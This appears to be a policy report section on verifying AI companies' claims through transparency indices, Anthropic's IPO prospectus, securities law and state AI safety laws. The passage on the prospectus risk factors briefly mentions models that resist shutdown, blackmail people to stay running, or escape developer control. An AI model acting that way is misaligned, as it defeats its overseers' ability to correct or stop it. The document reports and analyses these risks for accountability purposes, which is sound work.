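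None of these tests measures how much anyone benefited. OpenAI would have received the same point whether its work with Color Health got thousands of patients treated a month sooner or helped nobody. To find out whether patients were treated sooner, someone would have to compare waiting times at clinics that used the system with those at similar clinics that did not.

### What a company does and what it publishes

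The researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed. A company could pass by publishing a well-written account of mediocre security for its model weights, but it would score zero for excellent security it had not disclosed.

IBM and Nvidia may have lost points for security measures they use but hadn't disclosed. Both sell security services to other companies, but neither had clearly disclosed using such measures when training its own models. Both therefore scored zero for protecting weights, though it would be surprising if they did nothing. Some secrecy about security is also reasonable, and the researchers accept that complete openness could make weights easier to steal.

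The tests on sharing information had a similar problem. To pass the test on sharing with governments, a company needed public evidence that it regularly shared non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because they had formal agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models. A company that briefed officials confidentially every week could still have failed for lack of public evidence.

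A company could also earn credit for its disclosures despite bad conduct. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two organizations that fight child sexual abuse. The researchers noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of such abuse, but they had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. A point therefore shows that a company documented a relevant step, while a company may miss a point only because it published too little.

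The researchers found that only the commitment on public reporting gave the public a way to check what companies had done. Companies could largely judge their own compliance with the other seven, and the researchers disagreed with some of their conclusions. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers had already counted that material as public reporting and required information sharing to go further. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but had not said that it covered its AI systems.

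Salesforce could settle its dispute by publishing the programme's scope. Meta's dispute is harder to settle because the commitment doesn't explicitly require shared information to be non-public. That requirement is the researchers' interpretation, although a separate promise to share information would add little without it.

The researchers recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report regularly on their progress. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken on each. The page makes the commitments much easier to check, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept them.

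### An index that scores only disclosure

Some of the same researchers also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which claims to measure only disclosure and so doesn't confuse it with conduct. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model's abilities and risks, and its use and impact. The latest edition is from December 2025.

In that edition, companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The average in 2024 was 58, but the two editions covered different companies and used different indicators, so the fall doesn't show that each company became more secretive. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

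IBM had scored only 53% on its White House commitments. The two results are compatible, because a company can be very open about how it built a model without describing how it guards the weights or red-teams for dangerous uses. IBM was one of seven companies that submitted their own transparency reports to the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

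Inviting companies to submit reports partly solves the problem of undisclosed practices, because companies can earn credit by supplying information they had left out. In the 2024 edition, each company disclosed new information relevant to about 17 indicators on average. But this doesn't help verify the information, and a company that declines to take part may still lose points for things it does well.

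The index doesn't score claims that AI is automating a company's research. It comes closer to claims about benefit, because it scores what companies disclose about the use and impact of their models. All 13 companies did badly on this, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* states that they share little or no information about their models' societal impact. Better disclosure would make claims of broad benefit easier to check, but a high score wouldn't show that the benefit was broad, because a company could get full marks for disclosing that most of its users were rich.

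### An index that also judges conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, goes further and tries to judge what companies do. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators and graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to the 2.3 for a C+ that one passage in the index gives it a C+.

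The standards behind OpenAI's C were very different from those of the White House tests, so the grade isn't necessarily a sign of a sharp decline, even though the company had passed 83% of those tests. A company could pass a White House test by taking one relevant step, whereas the experts judged whether its precautions were good enough.

The institute used evidence that the White House study did not. It surveyed companies about practices they had not disclosed, and five of the nine replied. The experts also saw news reports, allegations from lawsuits and the results of outside safety benchmarks, which let them compare policies with behaviour. For example, Meta's policy for protecting whistleblowers scored reasonably well, but the experts lowered Meta's grade because the company had actively enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it.

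The institute also publishes the index about twice a year, so it can notice when a company changes a promise. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development, including the one Anthropic dropped in February. Someone who assessed the companies only once could have given the new policies full marks without noticing that the old ones were stricter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes these changes as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

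Surveys can also penalize companies for being candid. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the index lists this among the industry's weaknesses. Companies that did not answer the question may have done the same or worse, but the experts had no admission from them to criticize. An index could reduce this problem by treating a missing answer as no better than a bad one.

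Letting the experts use their own judgement also makes the grades harder to check. They gave the indicators whatever weight they thought right, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders can read the evidence but can't recalculate a grade, whereas they can recalculate the White House scores.

The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. It lists an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence among its own projects, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Some of the experts are outspoken too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*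 (Cumming, 2025). Few companies are likely to satisfy an examiner with that standard. This affects the grades more than the ranking, because a severe examiner can still be fair to all nine companies.

The index covers automated research only as a danger. The experts considered whether companies had tested their models for the ability to do AI research, and one of them praised Anthropic's tests. The index criticized xAI for publishing no data on this ability. The experts did not grade the accuracy of any company's claims about how much of its research AI was doing. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five days before OpenAI published its plan and three months before OpenAI announced its research intern.

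Benefit receives even less coverage. In its indicator for a company's structure and mandate, the institute records lasting commitments to "benefit sharing", focusing on legally binding ones. The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI is relevant to this indicator, but no indicator measures how much of the $25 billion the foundation has spent or whom the money has helped.

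## Legal duties, from Anthropic's share prospectus to state disclosure laws

A poor grade in an index may embarrass a company, but investors can sue one that misleads them when it sells shares. Anthropic accepted that risk on 26 October 2026, when it published its registration statement for a public offering. Companies file this document, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. It contains the prospectus, which describes the company and its risks to investors. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains that a company can't sell the shares until the statement has taken effect. Anthropic amended its S-1 on 2 November.

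### What Anthropic told investors

In the amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, the threshold METR was studying at the time. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates for future models and had not designated any current model as over the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously been slow to notice a large speedup in its research, and that this could happen again. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates this passage into Chinese.

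The admission weakens the reassurance about current models, because a company that missed one acceleration could be missing another. Anthropic may have meant the months after October 2025, since in April it still attributed its models' faster improvement to causes other than AI.

Anthropic's estimates of the pace in two other documents sound less urgent than "may imminently meet". In the system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's study, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. In its August risk report, it had put the speed-up at less than double. Both estimates can be true.

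The prospectus is also firmer about Anthropic's intentions than the company's June essay, *When AI builds itself*. In the essay, Anthropic said that Claude might come to improve itself continuously, a stage its timeline called "Closing the loop" and dated "20XX?". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, closing the loop was the core business plan by October, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed.

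Anthropic added in November that it did not anticipate being able to use Claude safely to design and build new generations of models without meaningful human supervision. This is a forecast about what will be safe, though 凤凰网 reported it as a promise to keep people involved. If Anthropic came to think that removing the supervision was safe, it could do so without breaking its word. Hunt reports that the company was considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep humans in control, but gave no date for them. The threshold comes from the same *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had already reached version 3.4 by July.

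The prospectus is in some ways more precise about benefit than the essays. In June Anthropic wrote that AI able to build itself could bring "enormous good for the world". Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that, according to the prospectus, 5% of the company's shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At May's $965 billion valuation, those shares would be worth about $48 billion, nearly twice the OpenAI Foundation's pledge. But the shares carry no votes while the fund holds them, so the fund could spread money but not power. The seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share.

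Anthropic also committed $200 million to working with governments to study AI's effects on the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An outsider could check whether Anthropic spent the money, but this research doesn't compensate people who lose their jobs.

### Why a prospectus is a different kind of claim

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to avoid misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can be held liable even for an honest mistake.

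Suppose an investor pays the offer price of $100 for a share that is worth $60 by the time of the lawsuit. The investor can claim up to $40. If the company proves that $30 of the fall came from a general slump in technology shares, the claim shrinks to $10.

Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they made a reasonable investigation. Anthropic's offering had 22 banks, each with a reason to ask what evidence supported "imminently". The public can't see what they asked, and the banks stood to earn fees if the sale went ahead. The SEC's staff also review registration statements. They publish their correspondence with the company no sooner than 20 business days after the statement takes effect, so any questions about Anthropic's claims could appear from mid-December 2026. But the staff review whether a company has disclosed enough and do not audit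 its research.

Section 11 doesn't cover an essay on a company's website. An investor who relied on such an essay would usually have to sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, and show that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had more reason to check a sentence in the prospectus than the same sentence in *When AI builds itself*.

Many claims about automated research are opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court set out how Section 11 applies to them. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But a company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, if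 the opinion contains a false fact, or if the company leaves out facts about its basis that would make the opinion misleading. For example, the Court said a company could mislead investors by saying it believes its conduct is lawful if it hadn't consulted a lawyer.

The same reasoning applies to a company that tells investors it believes AI has not doubled the pace of its research. Investors would assume that someone had tried to measure the pace. If nobody had, or if the company's best internal estimate was 2.5 times the earlier pace, the statement could be misleading even though it began with "we believe".

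Forecasts have less legal protection in an initial public offering than later on. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for many forward-looking statements by listed companies, provided they come with meaningful warnings or the company doesn't know they are false. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, though courts may still dismiss a claim over a forecast in a prospectus if specific warnings accompany it, under a doctrine called "bespeaks caution". The exclusion gives companies a reason to write about the future as a risk instead of a target, and the sentence about the threshold is among Anthropic's risk factors. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the safe harbour can cover forecasts in its quarterly reports.

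Courts also dismiss legal claims based on puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York treated the health insurer Cigna's general statements about ethics and compliance as puffery, even though regulators had found serious compliance failures at the company.

A specific claim about automation can expose a company to legal action if it is false. In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had required human help. An AI company that told investors its models ran experiments "without human involvement" would face a similar problem if its logs recorded people stepping in most of the time.

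### Which sentences could support a lawsuit

The table applies these rules to five statements by Anthropic, assuming each is in the final prospectus. The first comes from the founders' letter, as quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and the second is the company's stated purpose, from MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*.

| Statement | Could it support a claim under Section 11? |
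|---|---|
| Anthropic is "a deeply values-driven organization" | Almost certainly not, because it is vague praise |
| Its purpose is developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Not by itself, because no fact would show that it was false |
| 5% of its shares will go to a Public Benefit Fund | Yes, if Anthropic had no such plan when the prospectus took effect |
| It has not designated any current model as over the threshold | Yes, if it already had |
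| It "may imminently meet" the threshold | Only if Anthropic didn't believe this or left out facts that made it misleading |

The last two statements depend on what Anthropic knew and when. If an internal analysis had concluded before the prospectus took effect that AI had already doubled the pace of research, "may imminently meet" would have presented something that had already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic said in the amendment that it was still assessing the data, which makes a legal claim on that basis harder to bring, even though it later announced that it had crossed the threshold.

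OpenAI could face the same test if it goes ahead with its own offering. If it put its "internal belief" about March 2028 in a prospectus, buyers who sued might obtain emails and internal forecasts showing what its leaders really thought. They would usually have to survive a motion to dismiss first, because securities law pauses the exchange of documents until the judge rules on that motion. A court would probably treat "working to ensure the gains are widely shared" as puffery, so that statement would be much safer for OpenAI.

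Even a precise promise is hard to enforce under Section 11 if it concerns the distant future. Liability depends on whether the statement was true or misleading when the registration took effect, and buyers have at most three years from the offering to sue. A company that sincerely forecast in 2026 that AI would double everyone's income by 2035 would face no Section 11 liability in 2035 if incomes had not doubled. Buyers must also have lost money, so they can't collect damages for a false claim about automated research that never affects the share price.

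### Why the warnings may overstate

Risk factors protect the company that writes them. If a risk comes true and the share price falls, the company can point to the warning and argue that buyers knew. Shareholders have little reason to sue over a warning about something that never happens, so lawyers have good reason to include even unlikely risks.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They include models that resist being shut down, models that blackmail people to stay in operation, and models that inherit flaws from the AI models that built them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as the one in Meta's filing. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS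 News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

The length doesn't show how seriously Anthropic takes each danger. After a close reading, thezvi concluded that the company had played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering. Mills called the same pages the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. Both descriptions could be fair, since a document can describe an extraordinary danger in the same tone as a routine business risk.

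The warning about acceleration is unusual because it may also attract investors. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics could see it as promotion, since a company whose models will soon speed up their own improvement sounds like a good investment. The phrase "may imminently meet" protects Anthropic from one kind of lawsuit and also advertises its technology. That is a reason to give the warning less weight than a measurement, although METR's study, published three days later, largely supported it.

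Companies also can't use warnings to hide things that have already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had warned in general terms that privacy failures could hurt its business, without mentioning a flaw it had already discovered in its Google+ social network. Anthropic would have run a similar risk if it had warned only that it might fail to notice an acceleration, when it knew it had already failed to notice one. Its admission about the past is therefore better evidence than its warnings about the future, because the company had to disclose it and would have gained little by inventing something unflattering.

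These disclosures are for people who might buy shares. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. State laws on advanced AI come closer to this, because they require companies to publish safety information whether or not they sell shares.

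### What the state laws cover

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | The attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general |
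| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditors |

The details for New York come partly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and those for Illinois from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). In California and New York, a developer counts as large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

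The rule most relevant to published claims is in SB 53, which bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their safety frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

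These rules would rarely apply to a company that exaggerated how much of its research was automated. If it claimed that AI did 90% of its research when the true figure was 30%, it would have misled people about its progress, but not necessarily about catastrophic risk. Concealing how much research AI was doing is more likely to break the law, because it could also hide how easily a model could escape supervision, and so might mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

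Anthropic's August risk report shows how hard such a case would be. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, but the wording was literally true, and Anthropic could argue that it had written in good faith. The threshold is also part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. A misleading statement about the threshold might therefore not count as a misleading statement about the framework the law requires.

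Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu, or about $1 million every eleven minutes. The law's whistleblower protections may be a stronger deterrent, because employees can see the internal figures. But those protections cover reports of violations and catastrophic dangers, and an inflated productivity figure usually doesn't fall into either category.

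California also requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is the SB 53 requirement most relevant to automated research, much of which happens inside companies with models the public can't use. But the summaries cover risk, not the share of research AI does, and the state's open-records law doesn't give the public a right to see them.

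SB 53's definition of an advanced model may leave out some important ones. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken fewer. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold must still follow the law's rules for developers, but it doesn't have to publish the report required with each new model if that model is below the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, perhaps with AI's help, the definition could exclude more models.

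New York's law imposes similar duties, with fines, including for false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires companies to publish how much of their research AI does. Illinois also requires auditors but doesn't set a standard measure of automation. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework would need to examine the pace of research only if the framework depended on it. That would give companies a reason to put thresholds based on the pace of research in voluntary policies instead of their legal frameworks.

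### Proposals to require figures

The mandatory public tracking that OpenAI called for in September would be stricter than any of these laws. OpenAI did not specify which measures the law should require or who would check them. Without a required measure, one company could report agent-workdays and another the share of tasks that AI "leads", and nobody could compare the two.

Dean Ball of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional, favours requiring the largest companies to have outside evaluators inside their development teams and to have their safety practices audited. Ball also wants them to publicly report worrying AI misbehaviour, even when it caused no damage. Evaluators with that access could check a company's figures on automation, whereas a rule that only required companies to publish figures would rely on their own assessments.

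Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what OpenAI asked for. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials would need to measure that pace to enforce a limit, so companies would have to share some figures with them, but the public might still not see those figures. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

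A short, workable rule could require each large developer to publish ratings on Epoch AI's scale every six months and an auditor to check a random sample.

### Benefit is mostly outside these laws

None of the three state laws requires AI companies to report who benefits from their products. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others access to the hardware AI requires. But the state is responsible for CalCompute and still has to fund it, and the plan doesn't help the public check whether OpenAI or Meta has kept a promise.

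Consumer law covers some narrower claims. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. If Meta advertised a superintelligent lawyer for everyone, the FTC could likewise ask for evidence that it worked. The FTC would find it much harder to challenge the claim that everyone would get one, because that promise has no deadline.

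Lawmakers could make the claims about access easier to check by requiring companies to publish user numbers by country and plan, along with the model each plan provides. OpenAI and Anthropic already hold most of that information, and it would be much easier to audit than the pace of research.
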